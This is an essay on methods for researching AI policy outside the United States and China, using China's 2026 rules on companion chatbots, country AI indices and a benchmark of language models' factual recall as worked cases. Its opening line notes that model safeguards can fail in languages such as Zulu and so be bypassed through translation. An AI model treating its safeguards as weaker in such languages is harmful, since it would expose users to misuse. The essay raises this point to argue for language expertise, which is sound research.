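The best reason to pay attention to these countries is that safeguards on deployed models can fail in their languages. If a safeguard fails in Zulu, anyone with translation software can get around it, including someone in London. Even developers who care only about the worst kinds of misuse therefore need people who know the language.

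Infrastructure matters much more in some countries than in others. Segun and colleagues say that Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers and about 2 percent of its data centres, so few African governments could interrupt a large training run today. But Chinese companies rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, and the host countries can help or hinder American controls on those chips. Host countries will gain influence if developers build more of their computing capacity abroad.

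African countries have 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. They could help pass a resolution on AI, or deny it a convincing majority. But such resolutions don't bind the United States or China, so the votes matter more for building support for a treaty than for enforcing one.

Misuse can happen anywhere, especially with models that people can download. Segun and colleagues cite an archive of more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorists and other violent extremists. This is only weak evidence about the worst risks, because propaganda is far from a global catastrophe. If downloadable models could help someone make a biological weapon, knowing which countries can detect an attack would become much more important.

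Galdon Clavell and Magaard make a different objection, that the new AI safety institutes focus on frontier models and have no mandate to examine the systems already used to decide who gets welfare, credit or medical attention. They found fewer than 20 independent evaluations, published over the past decade, of systems in use in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, although Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. Rich countries have the same kind of institute, but they also have other people who check deployed systems.

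One striking case is a system that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. It predicted which children would enter a programme that separates them from their families, because the model could predict that outcome best, but officials described it as predicting which children were at risk. A child in great danger could still get a low score if the authorities had never noticed them.

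The system's main accuracy measure was 0.94 out of 1, which sounds excellent. It describes how often the model ranks a child who was later separated above one who wasn't. But only about 3 in every 1,000 children were separated, and the system flagged the top 5 percent. Applied to all 3.9 million children, these figures give:

- children later separated: 3,900,000 × 0.003 = 11,700
- children flagged: 3,900,000 × 0.05 = 195,000
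- separated children flagged, at the reported detection rate of 73 percent: about 8,500
- separated children missed: about 3,200

Only about 1 in 23 flagged children would be separated. That rate might be acceptable if a flag led to an offer of help, but not if it led to an accusation. The institution that commissioned the audit never published it, so nobody else can check these findings.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard stand to gain from the argument, because Eticas carries out audits and they want funders to pay for more audits. They also rely heavily on their own work. They exaggerate when they suggest that the institutes ignore ordinary harms, since Kenya's contribution to the joint test was about fraud. But they are right on their main point, that testing a frontier model in a laboratory wouldn't have shown that this system was looking for the wrong thing.

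These works don't claim that auditing a child-welfare system reduces the risk of human extinction. It might do so indirectly, if officials who learn to inspect simple systems become better at inspecting powerful ones, but none of the works tests that idea. Much of the dispute is therefore about which harms a researcher should try to prevent. A researcher who cares only about extinction can reasonably leave the child-welfare system to others, but she still needs to know about more than two countries to answer several of the questions below.

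| Research question | Position it fits | Countries to study first |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model? | Frontier countries matter most | United States and China |
| Can companies avoid chip controls by renting computing power abroad? | Risks are worldwide | Countries that host the data centres |
| Do a model's safeguards work in other languages? | Risks are worldwide | Countries where people speak those languages |
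| Who would act on a warning about an AI-assisted attack? | Risks are worldwide | Every country that might receive the warning |
| Would governments join a treaty and let others check that they comply? | Both of the above | Frontier countries, then likely supporters and opponents |
| Does a hospital, welfare or police system harm people? | Present harms need attention | The country that uses it |

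## How can a researcher study another country's AI policy from outside?

A researcher can learn a good deal about AI policy in China or Brazil without living there. The steps below combine ordinary practice in law and political science, and the researcher will often need to return to earlier steps.

1. Define the question and choose the countries.
2. Find the authoritative text and its legal rank.
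3. Identify the bodies that issued it.
4. Compare the drafts with the final version.
5. Trace who shaped the changes.
6. Look for enforcement.
7. Interview people who took part or who have to obey the rule.
8. Ask local experts to review the findings.
9. State confidence claim by claim.

China's rules for human-like AI interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, are a convenient case for trying this out. They show how the Chinese state gets large AI companies to change a product, and both the draft and the final text are public. The rules apply to chatbots that act as a friend, relative or partner, a subject far removed from the risk of human extinction.

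### The question and the choice of countries

A researcher can ask whether China's new AI rules led ByteDance and Alibaba to withdraw features from their chatbots, and who decided what the rules would require. This is better than asking how China regulates AI, which is too broad to answer. The narrower question specifies the companies and the event, so evidence could show that the expected answer is wrong.

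Researchers who compare countries usually choose either similar ones, so that fewer differences could explain a result, or very different ones, to see whether a pattern holds widely. Each extra country leaves less time for the others. In *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'*, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021) studied only the European Union and the United States, citing an "inevitable trade-off between breadth and depth". This left them time to examine whether each government was carrying out its stated aims. Schwab and colleagues instead covered many jurisdictions but conducted few interviews.

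An in-depth comparison has its own drawbacks. Roberts and colleagues chose the pair for their influence and for the values they supposedly share, such as democracy and the rule of law, so the findings are of little use for understanding governments that lack both. Detailed findings also go out of date. Roberts and colleagues described a draft of the EU's AI Act with fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or 30 million euros, and warned that the draft could change. The highest fines in the final law are 7 percent or 35 million euros.

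A common mistake in comparing countries is to look abroad for the institutions of one's own. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which drafted the chatbot rules, resembles an internet regulator, but it is also the office of a Communist Party commission under a second name. In a table of countries with an "independent regulator", China would get a "no". A reader might conclude that the CAC is weak, although its Party connection probably gives it more power over companies.

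Comparing what institutions do is safer. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with a Californian law on the same kind of chatbot. Both require reminders to take a break, after two hours in China and three in California. To enforce the rules, California relies largely on users who can sue for damages, whereas China relies on supervision by the CAC. A researcher who searched Chinese court records for similar lawsuits would probably find few and might wrongly conclude that nobody enforces the rules.

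### The text and its legal rank

Searching in English is a poor way to find China's rules on human-like AI services, because translations of their title vary. The law firm Latham & Watkins translates their subject as "Human-Like Interaction Services". Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanised Interactive Services* uses "humanised" in its title but "anthropomorphic" in its timeline. *Tentative Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic Interaction Services Using Artificial Intelligence* (Mok, 2026) offers subscribers an English version of the draft, but "tentative" could make a reader think that such measures aren't binding yet. Searching for the Chinese title, 人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法, avoids these problems.

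The Chinese text is authoritative. The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) translated all 32 articles into Japanese for Japanese companies that invest in China. A researcher who reads neither language can machine-translate both versions and ask a Chinese speaker about any passage where the translations differ.

A document's legal rank is easy to get wrong. In China, laws passed by the national legislature rank above the State Council's regulations, which rank above ministries' rules. Other official documents, often called "normative documents", rank lowest and can't create penalties. *中國15日實施AI服務新規 豆包千問智慧體功能下架*, a Taiwanese report from 聯合新聞網 that draws on a mainland news site, calls the chatbot measures a normative document. *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务* (李, 2026), in the Guangdong newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, calls them a ministerial rule.

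The text shows that 李 is right. Five agencies issued it as Order No. 21, and Article 30 allows fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (roughly $28,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health. Those are the maximum fines that the State Council set for ministerial rules in 2021.

The rank also explains why the fines are tiny for a company like ByteDance. But Article 30 applies these fines only where no higher law provides a penalty, and the personal information law, for example, allows much larger ones. Jia and Long (2026) point out in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that China has no dedicated AI statute, so its AI rules have to rely on general laws like this one. A researcher who read only the chatbot rules would underestimate how much a company could be fined.

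### What translation programmes leave out

Most English-speaking researchers learn about Chinese policy from documents that someone else has chosen. DigiChina, which began at the think tank New America in 2017 and later moved to Stanford University, translated laws and strategies and published experts' comments on them. Its translation of China's 2017 AI plan is the standard English version. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates official and technical documents, mainly for people who work on American policy. Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter consists largely of articles and essays by Chinese journalists and scholars that he finds interesting.

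CSET and ChinAI were both publishing new translations in 2025. It is less clear whether DigiChina still adds any, and its best-known work on AI dates from 2017 to 2023. An archive can stay online long after its translators have stopped, so a researcher should check the date of the newest entry before concluding from a missing document that nothing has happened.

Translation programmes choose documents to suit their readers. A Washington audience wants national strategies and anything related to security, and a newsletter needs articles that are surprising or well written. Programmes of either kind will rarely translate a dull notice from a provincial office, though it may matter more to companies. To estimate this selection bias, a researcher could list all the documents the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in one month and count how many are available in English.

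Translation can also give a document more authority than it has at home. In 2024 CSET translated Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, a proposal by a group of legal scholars. CSET identifies the source and translator and explains in its introduction that the draft circulated among scholars, but the text looks like a bill to an English reader who skips the introduction. AGORA, an ETO archive of AI laws, gives its copy, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, the status "proposed, but is not yet enacted". AGORA warns that the translation is unofficial and may be out of date, but nobody with the power to legislate had proposed this text.

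Drafts also attract more attention than they deserve because they come first. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explained the chatbot rules to English readers while they were still a draft and Chinese commentators were arguing about them. Several duties in that draft are not in the final rules, so a researcher who stopped reading that winter would now describe the rules incorrectly.

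### The agencies and the changes

The CAC alone issued the draft of 27 December 2025, which was open for comment until 25 January 2026. The postal address for comments shows that the Network Management Technology Bureau was responsible for it. The final version of 10 April also carries the names of the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. All five agencies must have accepted the wording, but their names don't show which asked for changes.

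The final text also shows where to look for records. Companies submit their safety assessments to the cyberspace office of their own province, which reviews them every year. That office is presumably Zhejiang's for Alibaba and Beijing's for ByteDance, so a researcher who contacted only the national CAC might ask the wrong office.

Comparing the two texts article by article reveals changes in both directions.

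| Subject | Draft | Final rule | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction with people | Only continuing emotional interaction | Looser |
| Training on users' chats | Needs each user's separate consent | Needs it only for sensitive personal information | Looser |
| User announces suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the chat, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes, for example by offering help, and makes the same contact | Looser |
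| Minors | Companionship allowed if a guardian agrees | No virtual partners or relatives; other services need a parent's consent for under-14s | Stricter on partners and relatives, otherwise looser for ages 14 to 17 |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings | Looser |
| Serious safety hazards | Restrict the service, keep records, report to the authorities | Restrict the service and keep records | Looser |
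| Penalties | Warnings, correction orders, suspension | Fines as well | Stricter |

Much of the narrowing between the draft and the final version comes from one added word. The draft covers 情感互动, "emotional interaction". The final version, quoted by 甄 (2026) in *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行*, changes this to 持续性的情感互动, "continuing emotional interaction". Customer service, work assistants and research tools are exempt if they don't involve this kind of interaction.

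The change on safety hazards matters most to people who want incident reporting. That article no longer requires a company that finds a serious hazard to tell the authorities, though the company must still submit a safety assessment if the hazard could affect national security or the public interest. Someone who read only a summary stating that the final rule "covers serious safety hazards" would miss this change.

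### Who shaped the changes?

In process tracing, a researcher proposes a chain of events that could have produced an outcome and looks for the evidence each event should have left. Most evidence doesn't settle whether the explanation is right, but some can rule it out or nearly prove it. If companies first complained about the consent rule in May, their complaints can't have changed a text published in April. But a company's letter containing the exact sentence that later appeared in the rule would nearly prove that the company influenced it.

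The narrower consent rule, for example, is weak evidence of company lobbying. Singer and Sheehan wrote in February that almost all companies train on users' chats, that the draft would be a major blow to them, and that the provision was a prime candidate for softening or removal. Lobbying could explain the April text, but so could objections from the planning commission or second thoughts within the CAC.

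Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that lobbying was effective. She puts the chance of a softer rule at 80 percent if it was and 40 percent if it wasn't. Seeing the softer rule should raise her estimate from 50 to 67 percent (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4)), which is far from proof. The comments would help more, but the CAC doesn't normally publish them.

The same caution applies to judging the influence of individual critics. Jeremy Daum, an American scholar of Chinese law, had objected to the human takeover because a stranger suddenly joining a private conversation could make a suicidal user's distress worse. The final rule omits the takeover, perhaps because someone at the CAC agreed with him, or perhaps because companies complained that they would need staff on call day and night. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft standards for the CAC's technical committee, TC260,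 had proposed three tests for "emotional interaction": whether the system's emotion recognition is active, whether it affects the replies, and whether the replies follow a structured empathetic style. None of the three is in the final text, though they could still appear in a technical standard.

Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has done the best-known work of this kind. His *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) breaks rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI into their terms, concepts and requirements, then looks for the origin of each. He describes policymaking as a funnel with four layers: real-world events; Party ideology; debate among scholars, journalists and companies; and the bureaucracy that writes the final text.

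*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) follows the rules on algorithms back to official anger at news apps that chose stories without the Party's guidance. Protections for delivery workers came later, after a magazine investigated how algorithms put them under pressure. The paper also reports that the technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media, as a more neutral alternative to "deepfake". Two requirements in the same document can therefore have quite different origins, which a single account of "what Beijing wants" would miss.

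The method's weakness is that a plausible story is easy to write once the outcome is known. Singer and Sheehan's article is a better test because it came out before the final rule. They were right about the consent provision and about the CAC probably not applying such strict duties to every chatbot. They didn't anticipate the ban on virtual partners for minors or the fines. Both correct forecasts were about relief for companies. Four items are too few to judge a method, but a researcher who looks mainly for industry pressure may miss where rules are likely to get stricter.

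Process tracing also fails when it relies on officials' descriptions of themselves. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) repeats the CAC's statement that the measures will promote healthy development and protect people's rights. That statement is good evidence of how the CAC wants to present the rule but weak evidence of the motives behind it, for which earlier documents are more useful. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, cite a 2025 State Council document that calls for faster development of companion-type AI applications. The government was promoting these products while the CAC was preparing to restrict them, which makes a compromise less surprising.

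### What the companies did

On 4 July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would withdraw a feature called *zhinengti* (智能体) from their chatbot apps, Doubao and Qianwen, on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Tencent had already withdrawn its version from Yuanbao on 30 June.

Like *anquan*, *zhinengti* misleads foreign readers. It is the usual Chinese word for an AI agent, and 蔡 (2026), in *豆包、千問15日下線「智能體」 陸「人工智能管理法」同日上路*, defines it for Taiwanese readers as an assistant that can plan and carry out tasks by itself. An AI safety researcher could easily conclude that China had made its largest companies shut down autonomous agents. In *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (科技日报 [Science and Technology Daily], 2026), one expert says that the industry hasn't settled on a meaning for the word. Another connects the companies' withdrawal of *zhinengti* to the long-term memory and invented personalities of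 chatbots that users had built. But 甄 notes that the companies withdrew simple tools along with the virtual companions, and that Alibaba and Tencent hadn't said whether the tools would return.

To find out why the companies acted, a researcher needs triangulation, which means checking a claim against independent kinds of source. The sources disagree:

- ByteDance's notice mentions only a "product function adjustment".
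- Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, that the main reasons were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about what counts as continuing emotional interaction.
- An unnamed content-safety specialist told Southern Metropolis Daily that the companies needed new safety assessments and hadn't finished them.
- 聯合新聞網's *陸AI擬人化互動新規15日上路 豆包、千問AI代理同日下線* reports a Chinese financial site's view that these chatbots also used a lot of computing power and earned little.

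The last explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why two competitors chose the same day. ByteDance also told its users they could create new characters in Maoxiang, its separate role-playing app. If the company had only wanted to stop paying for such conversations, it wouldn't have sent them to another of its own products. A compliance researcher quoted by 李 thought ByteDance was isolating the risk. The rules support this reading, because they require app stores to check companion apps and act against any that don't comply, and losing Maoxiang would hurt ByteDance much less than losing Doubao.

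The number of articles that repeat a claim means little here. Newspapers in Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China all reported the same two notices, and several borrowed from one another, so ten articles may amount to a single source. Direct observation is better evidence. Beijing News's *告别“赛博恋人”？新规为AI情感陪伴戴紧箍，豆包、千问切割* (2026) reports that when its reporters opened both apps on the afternoon of 15 July, parts of the feature still worked, although Doubao no longer let users create characters. By the evening, Doubao's character section had disappeared.

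Researchers also need to check whether an enforcement action came before or after a rule took effect. 星岛头条's *AI拟人化管理办法7.15实施 豆包及通义千问同日下线智能体功能* (2026) reports that Shanghai's cyberspace office had briefed nearly 100 platforms and removed more than 14,000 user-made chatbots in a wider clean-up campaign before the new rules took effect on 15 July. The removals therefore weren't penalties under those rules, though they show that officials already had ways to remove chatbots.

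### Interviews

An interviewer will learn more from narrow questions about events than from asking what "China" thinks. She might ask a compliance lawyer when a client first decided to withdraw a feature, which article of the regulation caused the difficulty, and whether anyone at the Cyberspace Administration of China had offered an interpretation. For each answer, she should note whether the person saw the event, heard about it from a colleague, or is guessing.

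The most common mistake is to interview only people who speak English and answer email. In China, these tend to be scholars at leading universities, staff of international companies, and regular guests at track-two dialogues (unofficial talks between experts from different countries). They may know one another and repeat the same explanation. Someone who drafts standards or reviews assessments in a provincial office may never meet a foreigner.

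Before looking for people to interview, it helps to list the roles that matter. For the chatbot rules, these would include the CAC, TC260, a large company, a small company and users. One companion company told 李 that it planned no major changes, so interviewing only ByteDance and Alibaba would give a misleading picture of the industry. Users are easy to forget, but on 15 July, Beijing News found 344 complaints about such chatbots on a consumer site, including one from a self-described minor who had paid for a virtual companion that then lost many of its features. Researchers can reach a wider range of people by using an interpreter and asking each interviewee to suggest someone who disagrees with them.

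### Protecting the people who talk

A foreign researcher can usually leave if an interview causes trouble, but the person she interviewed can't. In *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2020), the political scientists Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 scholars, mostly based outside China. About 9 percent said that in the previous ten years Chinese authorities had "invited them to tea", a common expression for an informal interrogation. The survey didn't measure what happened to the people who had spoken to these scholars, and their risk is probably harder to discover and sometimes worse.

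Before signing a consent form, an informant should know who will read the work, who pays for it and whether a government might use it. A Chinese lawyer might explain the chatbot rules to an academic but refuse if she knew that the American defence department was funding the project. She should also be able to skip questions, withdraw later and see her quotations before publication. The researcher should ask for her consent again at that stage, because a remark that was harmless during the interview may have become dangerous since.

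Readers can often identify a source even without a name. "A Beijing law professor who advises TC260 on emotional AI" may describe only one person. "A Chinese lawyer" is safer but makes it harder for readers to judge how much the person could know. When protecting the source conflicts with informing readers, the researcher should use the vaguer description and lower her confidence in the claim.

The researcher should let the informant choose how to communicate, store names separately from notes, and avoid recording unless there is a good reason. She shouldn't ask for unpublished documents, which are especially risky under China's secrecy and counter-espionage laws. Local assistants need the same protection as informants, since officials may question them after the researcher leaves. A university ethics committee can check the consent form, but its members may know nothing about the country,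 so the researcher also needs advice from someone who does. If a published interview already answers a question, she shouldn't put another person at risk by asking it again.

### Local review and levels of confidence

Local experts can catch errors in things an outsider wouldn't think to check, such as the meaning of *zhinengti*. They are most useful when given a list of separate claims to mark as wrong, out of date, misleading or incomplete. Two reviewers with different interests, such as a company's lawyer and an academic critic, are better than one. Dong and Wang would make demanding reviewers, because they argue in print that the final rule defines its main concepts poorly and leaves unclear which companies it regulates. An official might object to such criticism for political reasons, so the researcher should ask for evidence rather than accept every correction. Reviewers who later share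 responsibility for the conclusions may deserve to be joint authors.

Researchers abroad won't be able to learn some facts, and most people in Beijing don't know them either. These include the comments that companies sent to the CAC, the disagreements among the five agencies, any private instructions to ByteDance or Alibaba, and the contents of the safety assessments.

A single label such as "moderate confidence" for the whole study would hide large differences between its claims. As of July 2026, the evidence on the chatbot rules supports these judgments:

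| Claim | Main evidence | Confidence | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measures are binding and rank as a ministerial rule | Order number, issuing agencies, fines | Very high | Nothing more needed |
| The final version weakened the consent rule for training data | Both texts | Very high | Nothing more needed |
| Pressure from companies caused that change | Companies' interests; Singer and Sheehan's forecast | Low to moderate | The comments, or an official who handled them |
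| The rules contributed to the withdrawals from Doubao and Qianwen | Matching dates, expert accounts, the move to Maoxiang | High | Company records, or staff who took part |
| Regulators privately told the companies to withdraw the features | None | Unknown | Someone present at the conversation |
| ByteDance gave up AI companions | Its own notice suggests the opposite | Very low | A later check of Maoxiang |
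| Regulators strictly enforce the new rules | Earlier removals in Shanghai only | Unknown | Penalty decisions dated after 15 July |

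## How far can country indices and language models replace local knowledge?

A researcher can spend weeks on the drafts, notices and interviews behind a single Chinese rule. If she has to compare fifty countries, she will probably turn to a country index, which scores each country's AI policy or capacity, or ask a language model. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares nine indices. Some measure a country's AI industry, and others measure its government or its respect for rights.

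### How a country becomes a score

Index makers first choose indicators, which are questions narrow enough to answer with evidence, such as whether a country has published an AI strategy. Researchers then code the evidence, which means turning it into numbers by a fixed rule, for example 0 for nothing, 50 for a draft and 100 for a law in force. Finally, the makers put the indicators on one scale, choose a weight for each, and add them up.

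Choices at any of these steps can change the ranking. For example, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which describes Stanford University's index of AI activity, reports that small countries such as Singapore do especially well when the indicators are measured per person.

Missing data forces another choice. Take Arvenia, the fictional country whose strategy promises an AI regulator, and suppose an index has three indicators of equal weight. Arvenia gets 100 for its strategy and 0 for binding law, and the coder finds no evidence about enforcement. The makers could then:

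- leave enforcement out: (100 + 0) / 2 = 50
- use the average for Arvenia's region, say 20: (100 + 0 + 20) / 3 = 40
- treat no evidence as zero: (100 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 33

All three methods are defensible, and none would reveal what Arvenia's older regulators do in practice.

The consultancy Oxford Insights filled gaps in an earlier edition of its Government AI Readiness Index with averages from countries similar in region and income, according to *Data Critique*, a page on a University of California website. It left out seven countries, including North Korea and Tuvalu, that had data on fewer than half of the indicators. All seven appear in the 2025 ranking. The OECD also estimates missing values in its index of member countries. By contrast, the industry association WITSA tracks 128 economies in *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development* (2026) but doesn't score 23 of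 them because it lacks data. A missing score is more useful to a researcher than an average taken from other countries, because she can see that she needs to ask someone.

### Where two indices disagree

The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI came out in July 2026. The 26.8 percent figure for African states came from the first edition. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the index's makers hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect the evidence. The index covers policy, civil society and enabling conditions, and now assesses whether a framework exists separately from whether it is implemented. The experts found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of the cases where a framework was active.

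Oxford Insights instead measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars. The weights below are calculated from their published scores. They reproduce the order of the top ten and, to two decimal places, the printed totals for Saudi Arabia, India, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and Fiji. They don't reproduce the totals for Australia and New Zealand, which may be left over from an earlier version of the report.

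| Pillar | Weight | United States | China | Kyrgyzstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | 92.5 | 92.5 | 16.0 |
| AI infrastructure | 25% | 91.8 | 78.4 | 43.9 |
| Governance | 15% | 82.5 | 91.1 | 31.0 |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | 92.9 | 49.0 | 46.9 |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | 88.2 | 74.7 | 22.2 |
| Resilience | 10% | 78.3 | 77.3 | 34.8 |
| World rank | | 1 | 8 | 119 |

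The United States ranks first in the Oxford index, but at least 20 countries score higher than its 53.34 out of 100 in the Global Index on Responsible AI. Most of this disagreement arises because the two indices measure different things. Half of the Oxford total depends on infrastructure and the strength of the AI sector, where the United States has a large lead. On Oxford's governance pillar alone, 26 countries score higher than the United States, so the two indices nearly agree when we compare the parts that cover similar things.

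Kyrgyzstan is harder to explain. It scores 51.64 in the Global Index on Responsible AI, which puts it second in Asia, ahead of South Korea, Singapore and China. But it does badly even on Oxford's governance pillar, so the indices' different subjects can't be the only reason for the gap. The Digital Code that Kyrgyzstan's president signed in the summer of 2025, which includes rules on AI, may help explain it. A local expert would know about the code, while a team abroad might miss it or classify it as general digital law. Or the local expert may have been generous, since one person collected the evidence for the whole country. Someone who reads Kyrgyz or Russian could probably find out which explanation is right in a day or two by comparing the code with the evidence behind each score.

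China's rank depends even more on who compiles the index. A Chinese research centre ranked it second in the world (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Report ranks nation second after US*, 2026), whereas the Global Index on Responsible AI ranks it fifth in Asia. Iida and colleagues rank China eighth but concede that this is probably too low, because its government discloses little about its AI projects and outsiders have limited access to data on their use. This may be why China scores barely above Kyrgyzstan on public sector adoption, since a government that doesn't publicise its AI systems can get the same score as one that has very few.

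The resilience pillar looks the most relevant to AI safety, but it can mislead. Kenya scores 70.7 and Canada 67.6. Iida and colleagues cite membership of the international network of AI safety institutes when explaining results on this pillar. Kenya is a member, but its score doesn't show whether it has an institute of its own.

Changes over time are even less reliable. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the Oxford ranking in one year, but Oxford Insights had changed its question and its indicators. The Philippines was 49th in December 2025, as Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026) reported, and rose to 43rd in January because Oxford Insights had corrected wrong scores. Percentages can also make progress look better than it is. The Global Center on AI Governance reports that the average number of topics covered by countries' frameworks rose 88 percent in the Global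 South, from 2.5 to 4.7, and 35 percent in the Global North, from 8.2 to 11.1. But the gap between them grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

### Asking a language model instead

Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, tested how well language models remember facts about countries. He used four models that anyone can download: Llama 4 Maverick from the American company Meta, Mistral Large 3 from France, and Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 from China. The facts came from a database he had compiled from 11 international sources. Each was a figure for one country in one of six years between 2010 and 2023, such as its number of AI patents. He put about 2,990 of these facts to each model in three different wordings, which makes 35,880 questions (2,990 × 3 × 4). The models answered as follows:

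- 27.4 percent of answers were within 10 percent of the recorded value.
- 71.8 percent were numbers further off than that.
- About 0.9 percent were vague, or concerned a different country, year or indicator.
- Fewer than 0.1 percent were refusals.

The most worrying result for a researcher is that the models almost never declined to answer, even though Hung's basic question allowed them to by asking for a specific number "if the information is available to you". A confident answer was therefore no sign of a correct one. Asking twice wouldn't have helped much either, because the results were consistent 90.1 percent of the time when Hung repeated a sample of the questions.

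Mistral's model did best, with wrong numbers in 61.2 percent of its answers, and Meta's did worst, with 85.1 percent. Whether a developer was Chinese or Western made no clear difference. The wording of the question mattered more, and asking how a country compared with its regional average raised accuracy from 23.5 to 31.7 percent.

Accuracy was 42.2 percent on regulation and 1.8 percent on safety, but Hung uses both words narrowly. "Regulation" covers whether a country had published a national AI strategy and how many AI bills it had passed. "Safety" covers the total computing power used to train a country's models and their total size. Neither category tests whether a language model understands a law. The computing power figures are estimates, often uncertain by far more than 10 percent, so some answers marked wrong may be as good as the recorded ones.

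### Why were the answers on Africa better?

The models were more accurate on poorer countries, although Hung had expected the reverse because less of their training text is about those countries. Accuracy was 35.1 percent for Africa, 30.2 for the Americas, 28.1 for Asia, 24.4 for Europe and 23.5 for Oceania. After he adjusted for the model, year and topic, the odds of a wrong number were still about half as high for Africa as for Europe.

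He offers two explanations for the result and doesn't conclude that the models know more about Africa. One is that a tolerance of 10 percent favours countries with small numbers, but his example doesn't support this. In it, an answer of 40 publications counts as right if the true figure is 44, but an answer of 12,000 for the United States is wrong if the true figure is 15,000. The first answer is 9 percent too low and the second is 20 percent too low, so the American answer is worse. For very small counts, the tolerance is harsher, since the only whole number within 10 percent of 3 is 3.

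The database has figures on computing power almost only for rich countries, and the models fail on those figures. He offers this as his other explanation, but it can't explain most of the gap, because the safety questions concern only about 114 of the 2,990 facts and he had already adjusted for topic.

Countries with no AI laws seem a better explanation. Suppose one region has ten countries, eight with no AI laws and two with one law each, and another has ten countries with 37 laws each. A model has no information about the first region, so it answers 0 for every country there. It was trained on a good deal of text about the second region, and answers 30 for every country there. The 0 is right for eight of the first ten countries, but 30 is 19 percent below 37, so it is wrong for all of the second ten. The model scores 80 percent on the first region and 0 percent on the second, even though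 it has more information about the second.

Something like this could easily have happened in the real test. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* found that only 32 of 128 countries had passed any AI-related law since 2016, so someone who answered "none" for every country would be right at least three times in four. Hung's regulation questions cover bills in 124 countries, and strategies in 35 countries for two years each. Someone who answered "none" to every question on bills and got every strategy question wrong would still score about 48 percent (93 / 194), higher than the models' 42.2 percent. This assumes that Hung's database includes the zeros and that his scoring accepts them. An easy test would be to score the answers again without the zeros and compare each model with someone who always gives the same answer.

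Hung's earlier pilot, reported in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026), seemed to support his original expectation. During a two-day hackathon, he put 1,704 questions to one small model, Llama-3 8B. Of its answers, 44.0 percent were admissions of ignorance, 43.8 percent were evasive, and 11.4 percent gave a number or fact. Most of the countries that drew such admissions most often were in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean.

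But he didn't check whether any of the numbers were right. He had also asked about 2025, which was after the model's training data ended, so declining to give a number was the best response. The regional pattern is also weak. With only eight questions per country, one answer changes a country's rate by 12.5 percentage points, and Angola is among both the 30 countries with the most refusals and the 20 with the most numbers. The two results don't contradict each other, because the pilot measured how often a model gave a number and the later study measured how often the number was right.

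The 71.8 percent figure isn't a general error rate for language models. Hung labels every number outside the tolerance a "confident fabrication", even if it is 11 percent off or matches an older edition of the same source. The four models also worked from memory, whereas most researchers today would let a model search the web. All four date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models are now available.

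### Web search and translation

Web search should prevent many of the errors Hung found, though not all, because a model that can open a statute doesn't need to remember it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial tools that look up American legal documents before answering, in *Hallucination-Free?*. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions. The tests date from 2024, and newer tools are probably better. But American law is about the easiest case, since it is in English and well-funded companies maintain the databases. Results for Kenyan or Kyrgyz law could be much worse.

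Search also introduces errors, because a model can accurately report a page that is out of date, and a link to that page doesn't help a reader who has no reason to doubt it. If the model finds the news story from January 2026, it will report that the Philippines ranks 49th, and if it finds only English articles about the draft of China's chatbot rules, it will get those rules wrong too.

Machine translation is good enough to show what a document is about, which article sets the fines, and how large they are. It is less dependable on the words that create legal duties. Chinese statutes use 应当 (*yingdang*) to impose an obligation, but in ordinary Chinese the word means "should", and a translation that uses "should" makes a duty look like advice. Some researchers check a translation by machine-translating it back into the original language, but this wouldn't catch the mistake, because "should"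 can easily turn back into 应当.

General accuracy scores can also hide such errors. If a 30-word sentence has "may" where it needs "shall", 97 percent of the words are right, but the company's legal duty reads as a choice. Schwab and colleagues were therefore sensible to involve local experts, and better software wouldn't remove a real ambiguity such as that of *anquan*.

### When to use which

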